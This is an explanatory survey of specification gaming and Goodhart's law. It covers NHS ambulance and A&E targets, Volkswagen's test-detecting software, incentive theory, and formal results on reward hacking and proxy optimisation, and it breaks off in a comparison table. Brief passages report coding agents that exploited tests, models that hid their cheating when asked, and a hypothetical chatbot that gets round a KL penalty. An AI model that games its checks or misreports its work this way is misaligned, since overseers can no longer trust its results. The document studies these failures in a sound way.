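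Only England included the target in a public ranking, starting in 2002. The table shows how many of its roughly 31 ambulance trusts met that target, and how many met an older standard for less urgent calls (95 per cent within 14 minutes in towns or 19 minutes in rural areas).

| Year | Trusts meeting the 8-minute target | Lowest score of any trust | Trusts meeting the standard for less urgent calls |
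|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–01 | 3 | 42% | 13 |
| 2001–02 | 13 | 57% | 18 |
| 2002–03 | 17 | 67% | 13 |
| 2003–04 | 22 | 56% | 11 |
| 2004–05 | 26 | 68% | 7 |

The standard for less urgent calls had a smaller effect on the star ratings, and no effect during the six months covered by the last figure in that column. Wales had the same eight-minute target but no ranking. It missed the target, lowered it to 65 per cent and then to 60, and missed those too. Scotland also stayed below 60 per cent, and Northern Ireland reached 51 per cent in 2005–06.

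### Too many arrivals just under the limit

The health inspectorate found signs of gaming in the ambulance records. The number of calls normally falls gradually after the most common response times, with no jump at eight minutes. Some trusts had a spike at eight minutes and suspiciously few arrivals just after it. The inspectors extended the trend in calls between 7:01 and 8:00 to predict how many should fall between 8:01 and 9:00. In most of the trusts with a marked break at eight minutes, the actual number was outside the range expected by chance. One trust had a spike at every whole minute, but this was not a sign of gaming, because its staff recorded times to the nearest minute.

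Staff had "corrected" response times in about a third of trusts. Trusts could also improve their scores without falsifying times. Each trust set its own definition of category A, and the share of emergency calls placed in it ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent. Some trusts allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people in eight minutes. Staff at many trusts alleged that control rooms downgraded calls they expected to reach late, though the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. Many staff thought that arriving in 8.01 minutes and saving the patient counted as a failure.

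Bevan and Hamblin nevertheless conclude that much of the improvement was real. The inspectors estimated that even the largest corrections added at most 6 per cent to a trust's score, while scores had risen by up to 20 per cent since 1999. New managers in Essex also bought vehicles and improved staffing, and London's score rose from 40 to 75.1 per cent after it reorganised its service.

That estimate covers only the altered times. Nobody knows how much trusts gained from generous definitions of an emergency, which Bevan and Hamblin find more troubling. Falsification also continued. In 2006, after whistle-blowers contacted the NHS counter-fraud service, an audit found that 6 of the 31 trusts had recorded times inaccurately. Control-room staff in Wiltshire, which the inspectorate had already identified as one of the worst offenders, changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April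 2005 and July 2006.

So ambulances very probably arrived sooner, but that does not show that more patients survived. Bevan and Hamblin recommend also recording how often crews restart a patient's heart. If response times improved and that figure did not, someone would have to explain why.

*Transforming NHS ambulance services*, a 2011 National Audit Office report, credits the target with rapid responses but says it also led trusts to send several vehicles to one incident, adding up to millions of unnecessary journeys. The clock stopped when the first vehicle arrived, so sending a second improved the odds of meeting the target even if the patient needed only one.

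NHS England later piloted a replacement. According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, it gave call handlers more time to assess calls that were unlikely to be life-threatening. It also set some targets for ambulance services and hospitals to meet together, such as giving 90 per cent of stroke patients a scan or clot-dissolving treatment within 180 minutes of the emergency call. NHS England's medical director, Bruce Keogh, predicted, based on the pilots, that the changes would end the culture of "hitting the target but missing the point".

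### Four hours in the emergency department

Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that 23 per cent of patients stayed longer in 2002, but only 5.3 per cent did in spring 2004, although more people were using the service.

In 2004–05 the official figure for patients seen within four hours was 96 per cent, but only 77 per cent of patients in a national survey said they had been. Two years earlier, when most hospitals were officially at 90 per cent or more, the survey figure was 69 per cent. Patients may misjudge long waits, but they have no obvious reason to misjudge them less each year, so the eight-point rise in the survey is decent evidence of a real improvement, though a smaller one than hospitals reported.

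Recorded stays bunched at four hours, though less sharply than the ambulance times. Bevan and Hood report that hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when the government measured performance. Some left patients in ambulances outside until staff were sure of seeing them within four hours of entry, so those ambulances could not answer other calls. A related target required hospitals to find a bed for emergency patients within 12 hours, and some met it by moving trolleys into hallways and calling them beds.

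The worst documented harm came from a target for new outpatients. One major hospital met it for eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

Bevan and Hood are more sceptical than the later ambulance study. They accept that reported performance improved dramatically, but say nobody can tell how much of the improvement was genuine because the data were not systematically audited.

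### Cars that recognised the test

A limit on car exhaust is easier to specify than the quality of a hospital. US law sets a maximum for nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm health. Regulators check compliance by running the car on rollers through a fixed, published sequence of speeds, and Volkswagen's diesel cars passed this test.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads for *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). West Virginia University (2019), where the team worked, identifies the cars as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. On the laboratory cycle, the Jetta emitted 0.022 grams of NOx per kilometre and the Passat 0.016, both well below the limit of about 0.043. On the road, the Jetta exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and the Passat by 5 to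 20. The BMW stayed at or below the limit except on hilly country roads, where its emissions exceeded the limit by a factor of about 10.

The road tests showed the gap but not its cause. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes software that recognised the published driving cycle, ran the emissions controls fully during a test and cut them back substantially otherwise. Engineers had started work on the engine in 2006 and turned to the software when they realised they could not meet the new limit with a car that enough people would buy. They later had it check the angle of the steering wheel as well, to help it recognise a test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 cars had such software and emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx.

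Volkswagen gamed the emissions test with cars that met its requirements but defeated its purpose. The specification also included the law's ban on any device that switches off emissions controls, so Volkswagen broke a written rule, and it lied about doing so. An engine tuned to do well at the test's speeds, without software to detect a test, would be a clearer case of specification gaming. Falsified ambulance times are also closer to fraud than to gaming as Hood and Piotrowska define it, because their definition excludes outright lying.

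### What a road test changes

The ban on defeat devices was hard to enforce because the devices could recognise the test. Yacobucci (2015) noted in a briefing for Congress that American regulators had been dealing with such devices since 1973. A week after accusing Volkswagen in September 2015, the EPA announced that it would start screening for them. The settlement also required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with portable equipment.

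European regulators were already working on a broader change, adding on-road tests to the approval of new cars. A report by the ICCT (2014), the research group that had commissioned the road study, combined the American results with data on European cars and described a working group that was preparing the change. The European Union later adopted the tests.

A fixed cycle requires a car to be clean at one known sequence of speeds, while a road test requires it to be clean in traffic, on hills and in that day's weather. Software that detects the laboratory doesn't help a car pass a road test, so the easiest way to pass is more likely to be an engine that is clean in ordinary driving.

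The broader specification is harder to apply because the same car gives different results on different days. On a drive of nearly 4,000 km, the Passat averaged 0.26 grams per kilometre, with a standard deviation of 0.21, and it was below the limit on flat stretches at a steady speed. Regulators therefore have to decide which routes and temperatures count as normal and how much to allow for measurement error. A manufacturer could still tune its cars to do no more than those rules require.

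### Why weaker incentives can work better

The eye patients lost their sight because a hospital put its effort into the appointments that counted towards its target. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when an employer should expect this. Economists had usually modelled a worker with a single task, so paying for results made the worker try harder. Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled a worker with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Paying for one task then also draws the worker's attention away from the others.

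Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example was a proposal to pay teachers by pupils' test scores. Critics said teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills in the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who gave pupils the answers to a statewide test in 1989 to get a better performance rating.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a teacher on a fixed salary spends 16 hours a week on basic skills, which a test measures, and 16 on reasoning, which nobody measures. The school then offers a bonus for test results. For every £5 the bonus pays per hour spent on basic skills, the teacher spends 8 more hours a week on them and 4 fewer on reasoning. Pupils need both skills, so suppose the value of the teaching is the hours spent on basic skills multiplied by the hours spent on reasoning.

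| Bonus per hour of basic skills | Hours on basic skills | Hours on reasoning | Value of teaching | Weekly cost of bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 | 256 | £0 |
| £5 | 24 | 12 | 288 | £120 |
| £10 | 32 | 8 | 256 | £320 |
| £20 | 48 | 0 | 0 | £960 |

Test results improve with every increase in the bonus, so a head teacher who looked only at the results would choose £20. The small bonus does some good because the teacher works longer and still teaches plenty of reasoning. At £10, the school pays £320 for teaching worth no more than before. If the extra 32 units of value are worth less than £120, a fixed salary is the best choice, even though the teacher responds strongly to the bonus and the test measures basic skills accurately.

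Holmstrom and Milgrom's own model also allows for luck. With one measured task and a bonus of b per unit, the employer looks for the b that maximises

B(t) − C(t) − ½ r b² σ²

where t is the worker's effort on each task, B is its value to the employer, C is its cost to the worker, r is how much the worker dislikes risk, and σ² is the random error in the measure. The worker chooses t in response to the bonus. The last term grows with the square of the bonus, so a noisy measure is another reason to keep it small.

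They also suggest splitting the work between teachers. If one teaches basic skills and another teaches reasoning, the school can pay the first by results and the second a fixed salary, so the bonus no longer draws anyone away from teaching reasoning.

The ambulance figures partly fit the model, because as more trusts met the eight-minute target, fewer met the standard for less urgent calls. But weak incentives can also leave services slow, as they did in Wales, which had the same target without public rankings. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument therefore supports weak incentives where the unmeasured work matters a great deal, as with the eye patients, but not everywhere.

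### The cobras and the rats

Two stories about animal bounties often illustrate how people respond to a badly chosen measure. In one, the British in Delhi paid for dead cobras, so local people bred cobras for the money and released them when the payments stopped. The economist Horst Siebert named the "cobra effect" after this story in 2001.

The Friends of Snakes Society, in *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, compared the story of people breeding cobras for bounties with newspapers and government records from 1868 to 1894. The bounties were real, and Madras began paying two annas for each venomous snake in 1872. It spent £15,728 on more than 1.25 million snakes in a year. In May 1873 it halved the reward and limited it to cobras. The writer of a newspaper report on the cut mentioned an allegation that people were breeding cobras, but doubted it because there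 were so many wild ones to catch.

In 1877 officials in Bombay argued that higher rewards would encourage people to breed snakes, but cited no case. Ten years later the same government asked local naturalists, who called such breeding "highly improbable". They thought the rumour came from people who collected wild eggs and hatched them to claim the reward for any venomous snakes. The Society, an Indian conservation group, found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. Someone may still have bred cobras, but the famous version of the story has no documentary support.

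In a 2003 article, the historian Michael Vann used the French colonial administration's records to reconstruct the Hanoi rat bounty, including the rats running around without tails.

### Where the comparison with machines fails

Volkswagen's software resembles Charles Ofria's digital organisms, which evolved to stop copying themselves during a test. Ofria responded by measuring them in their normal environment, as a road test does with cars. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety summarises a paper that finds the same pressure to game a measure in brains, firms and peacocks. One of its examples is Lincoln Electric, which stopped paying typists by the keystroke after some apparently spent their lunch breaks pressing the same key repeatedly.

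But unlike the people at Volkswagen, the organisms did not know there was a test. One engineer admitted knowing about it when he pleaded guilty, as the Justice Department's *Volkswagen engineer pleads guilty* (2016) describes. Language models fall somewhere in between. Some coding agents have written in their reasoning that they were about to exploit a test, so ignorance of the intended goal does not explain their behaviour.

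People also differ in whether they will game a target. Bevan and Hood distinguish "saints", who report their own failures, from "honest triers", who neither volunteer nor hide them, and from two kinds of gamer. In 2000 St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to poor results in its heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the operations itself. An evolutionary search, by contrast, has no candidates that report their own scores as undeserved. Targets can weaken people's honesty, however, because managers who report truthfully see others overtake them.

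Asking people works if someone is willing to talk, as the ambulance whistle-blowers were. According to the Justice Department, Volkswagen employees misled regulators for more than 18 months, even as the questions became more specific. Asking AI models is no more reliable, since most of those that cheated in the UK AI Security Institute's tests did not admit it when asked.

People can also fear punishment and care about their reputations. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, which gives other manufacturers a reason not to do the same. A penalty in training affects only the system being trained, and nobody has shown that a model can feel shame. But fear also led staff to falsify ambulance times. The auditors who investigated Wiltshire wrote that where managers' jobs depend on specific targets, "there will be pressure to meet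 those targets".

Bevan and Hood therefore recommend changing the checks as well as the penalties. They want auditors to examine the data, inspectors to make random visits, and the government to keep some details of the measurement secret until afterwards. They compare this secrecy to the use of speed cameras, where drivers may know where the cameras are but not which ones are switched on. Held-out tests similarly hide part of the evaluation from coding agents.

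## Why optimising a measure separates it from the goal

Optimisers as different as ambulance managers, evolved circuits and chatbots have raised a score further than they advanced the goal it was meant to measure. Researchers have tried to explain this with models simple enough to allow proofs. Most of these models contain a goal, a measure of it, and an error, which is the difference between the two.

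*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that can break the link between a measure and its goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart.

### Selecting for the error

Regressional Goodhart needs nothing more than an imperfect measure. Suppose a company hires the highest scorer among 100 applicants. Each applicant's score is ability plus error. The two are independent, and both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages

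2.5 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5

Ability and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of a high score. The highest scorer's expected ability is therefore about 1.8, compared with 2.5 for the most able of the 100 applicants. The test was fair and nobody cheated, but choosing the highest scorer also meant choosing someone who had been lucky.

A better test reduces the loss. If the error varied half as much, the winner's expected ability would be about 2.2. Manheim and Garrabrant call this mechanism the most fundamental because it affects every inexact measure. Testing more applicants still helps, at least when ability and error follow bell curves. With 10,000 applicants, the winner would score about 5.4 and have an expected ability of 2.7. The score would exaggerate the winner's ability more, but the company would still get a better employee.

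### Extremes, interventions and adversaries

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a search leaves the range in which people observed the relationship between measure and goal. Imagine a plant that grows 10x − x² centimetres when it gets x spoonfuls of fertiliser. A gardener who has never used more than one spoonful has seen at most 9 cm of growth and, assuming growth is proportional to the dose, would expect 90 cm from ten spoonfuls. Ten spoonfuls would actually produce no growth. The same formula applies at every dose, but the x² term makes little difference at small ones. In other cases the relationship itself changes, as when a gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for.

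Causal Goodhart comes from acting on the world instead of choosing among existing options. A developer finds a windy ridge and covers it with windmills, which slow the wind that made the ridge attractive. In another of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, pupils who do well on one test also tend to do well on a second, partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, both sets of scores may rise, but one score will be a poorer guide to the other. In the simplest case, a teacher alters the marks without changing what the pupils have learned.

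Adversarial Goodhart requires someone else with different aims. Suppose an employer hires by an interview score equal to ability plus polish, and polish adds or subtracts one point. A recruitment agency that knows this puts forward its polished clients alongside some unpolished outsiders who are equally able on average. A client with an ability of 2 scores 3, and an outsider with an ability of 3 scores 2, so the employer hires the client, as the agency wanted. Manheim and Garrabrant associate this case with Campbell's law, the social scientist Donald Campbell's warning that people corrupt the indicators that others use for decisions. They reserve "cobra effect" for cases in which the regulator creates the conflicting aim by offering an incentive, as French officials did by paying for rat tails in Hanoi.

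### Why rare, large errors matter

The hiring example turned out well because bell curves make very large errors extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the tail, or far end, of the error distribution can determine whether hard optimisation is merely wasteful or does damage. They looked only at candidates above some threshold on the measure and asked whether a higher measure still went with more of the goal. In a weak Goodhart's law that correlation disappears, so more optimisation is useless, while in a strong one it becomes negative, so more optimisation is harmful.

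When candidate quality and measurement error both follow bell curves, a very high score is much more likely to come from a fairly good candidate with a fairly large error than from one enormous error, so the highest scorers are still good candidates. Among them, the correlation between score and quality falls towards zero, but extremely slowly.

A power law has a much thicker tail. Doubling the size of an error makes it rarer by the same factor, however large the error already is. Suppose the goal value lies between 0 and 1, and the chance of an error above x is proportional to 1/x^2.5. Errors above x then average about 1.67x. To score more than 3, a candidate with a goal value of 1 needs an error of at least 2, and a candidate with a goal value of 0 needs at least 3. Those who pass score 1 + 3.33 = 4.33 on average if their goal value is 1 and 5 if it is 0, so the worst candidates who pass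 have the highest average score.

A very high threshold barely distinguishes between candidates. To score more than 100, the good candidate needs an error of more than 99 and the bad one an error of more than 100. These errors are almost equally rare, so the good candidate is only about 2.5 per cent more likely to pass. As the threshold rises, the expected goal value first improves, then falls back towards what a random choice would give.

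El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors. If the overall correlation between measure and goal is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9 that threshold is roughly the top half, and at 0.99 it is the top 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. But their approximation for bell curves implies that a measure with a correlation of 0.99 stays informative until someone selects about one candidate in 50 billion. A designer who knows only the correlation therefore cannot tell how far it is safe to optimise.

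The effect of selection also depends on how common very good candidates are. If they are more common than very large errors, the measure becomes more reliable as selection gets tougher. Even with thick-tailed errors, the damage may begin only under very strong selection. In one example in which the goal also followed a power law, it began when about one candidate in 4 million was selected.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it has already shown. They compared 100,000 versions of the program, which differed in how sharply they reacted to the user's answers. They scored each version by an estimate of the user's satisfaction that was accurate except that it underestimated the drift. The estimate had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. The version with the highest estimate, 61,099, had a true satisfaction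 of only 986, while another version had a true satisfaction of 56,539. They present this as a sign that the danger is possible and don't claim that it shows what happens in practice.

### When the error depends on the goal

Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* and found that it made little difference when the goal and the error are normally distributed. As long as the goal varies more than the error, raising the measure keeps raising the goal, even though the correlation between them disappears among top scorers. They call this effect benign.

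When the error has a thick tail, it matters a great deal which candidates have the large errors, as well as how common such errors are. In one example, the goal value averages 1 and cannot go below 0, and the largest errors mostly occur when it is close to 0. Among candidates scoring above 10, the expected goal value is roughly 0.01 in one version and roughly 0.001 in a version with a thinner tail, so here the thinner tail gives the worse result.

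El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case relies on the same kind of dependence. They constructed errors that average zero and have the same spread at every value of the goal, but have thicker tails for worse candidates. Optimising the measure then drives the expected goal value down without limit, and checking only the average and spread of the errors would not reveal the problem.

Thick tails can also defeat the penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, a common safeguard in chatbot training. Majka and El-Mhamdi report a 2024 proof by Thomas Kwa and colleagues that, when rewards have a thick tail, there is always a policy with an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a low penalty and a low true reward. For example, a hypothetical chatbot might answer as before 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise give a reply that the reward model overrates by a million points, which would raise its average proxy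 reward by about 1,000. If the starting model gave replies overrated by more than x points with a probability of 1/x², the divergence would be only about 0.02, roughly a tenth of the divergence from picking the better of two answers. If the probability were e^(−x), a much thinner tail, the divergence would be about 1,000 and the penalty would easily prevent the change.

Thick-tailed errors, or errors that depend on the goal, could explain why the gold scores of Gao and colleagues' chatbots eventually fell.

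### Features missing from the proxy

A proxy can also fail without random error, because it leaves out things people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several features that people want more of. Each feature uses up limited resources and has a lowest possible value. A robot receives a proxy that covers only some of the features. The paper proves that if the robot settles on a state with the highest possible proxy score, every feature missing from the proxy is at its minimum.

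When the robot reaches the highest proxy score, every feature missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a feature in the proxy, and score higher.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a social media feed with four features: advertising revenue, the quality of people's interactions, the diversity of posts and the well-being of the community. The value of the feed is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy covers only revenue and interactions, and no feature can go below zero, a system that maximises the proxy ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their own simulation, the total rose at first and ended below its starting value, whichever two features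 they put in the proxy.

They also proved a stronger result, that optimising any incomplete proxy can eventually push the true value below any given level. The result depends on a condition called compactness, which roughly means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. It also requires that some feature missing from the proxy can fall far enough.

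Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper from 2026, objects to this stronger result and illustrates the problem with just two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Neither can go below zero, and resources limit them to states in which

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

True value is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A planner who can measure only happiness uses x as the proxy. The table shows one possible route from a starting point of 3 each. The planner first uses spare resources, then gives up beauty for happiness.

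| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises at every step, while the true value rises once and then falls. The last unit of beauty yields only 0.08 units of happiness. Starting from 2 and 2, the planner can reach 4 and 2 and then follow the same route to the end. The true value rises from 4 to 6 and then drops to 4.25, so the planner goes too far, but the result is still better than if it had done nothing.

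Neth first objects that although this world satisfies compactness, optimising the proxy starting from 2 and 2 still does more good than harm. The damage is limited because beauty cannot fall below zero. If it could fall to −10, the planner would end with a true value of about −5.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result therefore shows that optimisation would be disastrous if things could get bad enough, but not that they can.

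The other objection is that compactness excludes any measure of value that has a lowest possible level. Suppose a formula maps x + y onto a scale from 0 to 1 while keeping every state in the same order. The planner would make the same mistakes, but compactness would no longer hold, so compactness cannot explain the failure.

Neth replaces compactness with two conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every possible state with the highest true value, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum.
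- **Actual Balance:** some missing feature is above its minimum at the start, and every possible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the start.

Maximising the proxy never reaches the best state if Minimal Balance holds, and it ends in a worse state than it started in if Actual Balance holds. The example satisfies Minimal Balance from either starting point, since the best state has some beauty. Actual Balance holds from 3 and 3, where no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but fails from 2 and 2. Both conditions require only a ranking of states from better to worse, not an exact value for each.

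Actual Balance seems plausible wherever the present state already contains a fair amount of what the proxy leaves out. However, Neth's results describe where optimisation ends up, not how quickly it gets there, so a proxy could do good for years before that point.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy along the way. At 4 and 2 in the example, a small amount of resources produces about four times as much beauty as happiness, so the planner should switch to measuring beauty for a while. Repeated switches would bring the planner close to the best state. Neth replies that choosing when to switch requires measuring every feature and how much it matters, which the planner could not do in the first place.

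### Proxies that can never mislead

Ideally, no optimiser could raise a proxy at the expense of the goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalises this idea. It defines a proxy as hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward, and as unhackable otherwise.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because cleaning more of those two rooms never means a lower true total. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (true reward 1) above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (true reward 2). Rounding can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each room as 1 is unhackable.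 If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (true reward 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone (true reward 3).

All this assumes that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose instead that it can clean each room with some probability, that each room is again worth 1, and that the proxy again leaves out the kitchen. A robot that always cleans the attic and nothing else earns 1 from the proxy and 1 in true reward. A robot that cleans the attic nine times in ten and the kitchen every time earns 0.9 from the proxy and 1.9 in true reward. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy but nearly halves the true reward, so allowing probabilities has made a safe proxy hackable.

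Skalse and colleagues proved that, in every environment with a finite number of states and actions, a policy change can raise a proxy reward while lowering the true reward, unless the proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same reward. A proxy of the first kind is as hard to write as the goal itself, and one of the second kind is useless. The proof relies on the fact that a policy's expected reward is the sum of how often it takes each action in each state, multiplied by the reward for doing so. If small changes to those frequencies are possible in every direction, some small change will raise any other proxy and lower the true reward. Considering only policies that are already nearly optimal does not help, because small changes are still possible among them.

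Useful unhackable proxies exist when the agent has a finite list of policies to choose from. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original statement of this result by adding the requirement that the policies differ in more than one way. With only two policies, any proxy that ranks one above the other either agrees with the true reward's ranking or reverses it. The paper also proves a similar impossibility result for agents that plan inside a learned model of the world, but in that setting a finite list of policies does not guarantee an exception.

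Training usually adjusts a network's action probabilities by small amounts, so the impossibility result is more relevant to most current systems. But it is far from proving that their proxies will fail. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it considers every pair of policies, including pairs that training would never encounter. Under this definition, a reward for clean dishes would count as hackable if a dishwashing robot could neglect the dishes but happen to solve climate change.

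Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less demanding test, which they use with the penalty described earlier. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues restate it, a proxy is hackable if it is correlated with the true reward under some reference policy, but the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This resembles Actual Balance, which also compares the end result with a starting point.

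Even a small error in a proxy can make an agent miss the goal entirely. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that must pass through an intermediate state to reach its goal, then wait a long time before it can try again. The proxy is correct except that it also pays a twentieth of the goal's reward for each step spent in the intermediate state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the goal pays 100 and each round takes 1,000 steps. Pursuing the goal earns 0.1 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step from the proxy. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there and earns no true reward.

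### Why the goal rises before it falls

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, used geometry to explain why optimising a proxy often helps at first and then does harm. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates give how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies fill a solid with flat sides. Each reward function corresponds to a direction, and the further a policy lies in that direction, the more of that reward it earns.

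In a two-dimensional example, a walker in a fenced field tries to get as far east as possible, but the true reward is for going north-east, 45° away. In the open field, each metre walked east adds 1 to the proxy and 0.71 to the true reward. At the fence, the walker can get further east only by following it. If the fence turns the walker 30° towards the south, each metre walked adds 0.87 to the proxy and 0.26 to the true reward. If it turns the walker 60°, each metre adds 0.5 to the proxy but takes 0.26 away from the true reward. For turns towards the south, the true reward starts to fall when the turn and the 45° angle between the proxy and the true reward add up to more than 90°.

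Optimising a proxy reward is like walking across a fenced field where the proxy rises fastest to the east. As the walker meets more fences, the fastest route to a high proxy reward turns further from east, so the proxy rises less per metre and the true reward becomes more likely to fall. If the proxy points in almost the same direction as the true reward, the walker can turn further before the true reward could fall.

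The same picture gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer knows only that the true reward's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. Karwowski and colleagues proved that the walker can safely continue as long as each metre adds at least sin θ to the proxy, on a scale where walking due east adds 1. With θ at 45° the limit is 0.71, so the walker follows the 30° fence and stops at the 60° one.

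The rule is often too cautious because it protects against every possible true reward within that angle. If the true reward had been for going south-east, following the 60° fence would have added 0.97 per metre, and stopping would have been a mistake.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory in small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly generated rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of their experiments, but because the worlds were small and the rewards random, this figure cannot show how often real proxies fail. Early stopping prevented every fall, but gave up an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. It also needs a correct upper limit on θ, and a designer who sets the limit too low may do no better than with ordinary optimisation.

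### Limiting the optimiser

Early stopping is one way to limit an optimiser. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, proved that suitably limiting the optimiser can make even a very incomplete objective useful. In their model, the designer sets a fixed reward for outcomes, and a highly capable agent pursues it with full knowledge of its environment. Random behaviour is mostly harmless; an untrained humanoid robot, for example, falls over. A superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary objective might do far more harm by rearranging the world to suit that objective.

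Researchers have calculated the least information about the designer's wishes that a safe objective must contain. That amount depends on how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome, and on how many safe outcomes the objective has to cover in case the agent cannot reach the first few. For a coding agent in a large business, they suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to describe, and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

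The size of this requirement depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose that true rewards go up to 1, that anything below 0.5 counts as catastrophic, and that the agent can reach any given outcome with a probability of at most one in a million. If the average reward from arbitrary objectives plus half a standard deviation is 0.01, the formula requires about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes. The requirement would reach terabytes only if safe outcomes were far rarer. The proof also assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about the others, or only about others in the same group, but people's preferences have a great deal of structure.

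Marklund and colleagues then weakened the agent by penalising it for moving away from a baseline, the best behaviour available without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. They proved that, however little information the designer can supply, the agent does better than the baseline with some proxy and some strength of penalty. The only condition is that, among baseline policies that look equally promising in advance, some sometimes turn out better than others. A gentle push towards the better ones helps before the agent can reach anything extreme. They call this result Goldilocks' Law.

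The penalty uses KL divergence, and Kwa and colleagues showed that KL penalties can fail. The two results are compatible because Goldilocks' Law applies only to finite sets of policies and outcomes, and states only that a good combination of proxy and penalty exists, without giving a way to find one.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can tell in advance when optimising a measure will stop serving the goal, so developers need a firm limit on how hard they optimise general-purpose AI. They consider the strong, harmful form of Goodhart's law the plausible default because they think it can be avoided only under narrow conditions.

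These theorems give good reason for caution, but they do not show that every proxy fails, or that failure is the default. Optimisation stays useful when a proxy's errors follow a bell curve or have a thinner tail than the goal. Nobody has shown which kinds of error are typical of real measures, and Majka and El-Mhamdi list measuring these errors as a task for future research.

In the meantime, Neth suggests optimising the best available proxy, stopping when things start getting worse, and looking for a better one. This needs only a sense of whether the true value is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to get. Harm may appear long after the optimisation that caused it, and a decline may have some other cause, such as a natural disaster.

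## How the cases compare, and whether the distinction holds

The table compares twelve of the cases. "Wording satisfied" means the behaviour met the objective as written or programmed. The last column uses Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms: selecting for error (regressional), searching beyond the familiar range (extremal), acting on the measure or its link to the goal (causal) and facing people with other aims (adversarial).

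| Case | Objective | Intended goal | Wording satisfied? | Known stand-in? | How the failure came to light | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing boat | Game score | Finishing the race | Yes | Yes | Watching the boat | Extremal |
| Lego brick | A point on the brick 3 cm above the table | Grasping the brick | Yes | No, the team thought it equivalent | Watching the arm | Causal |
| Falling creatures | Average speed over ten seconds | Walking | Yes | No | Watching the creatures | Extremal |
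| Evolved radio | Strong output at a steady frequency | An oscillator | Partly | Yes, for strength | An oscilloscope | Extremal |
| Motorway merging | Average speed | Short journeys | Yes | Yes | Calculating journey times | Extremal |
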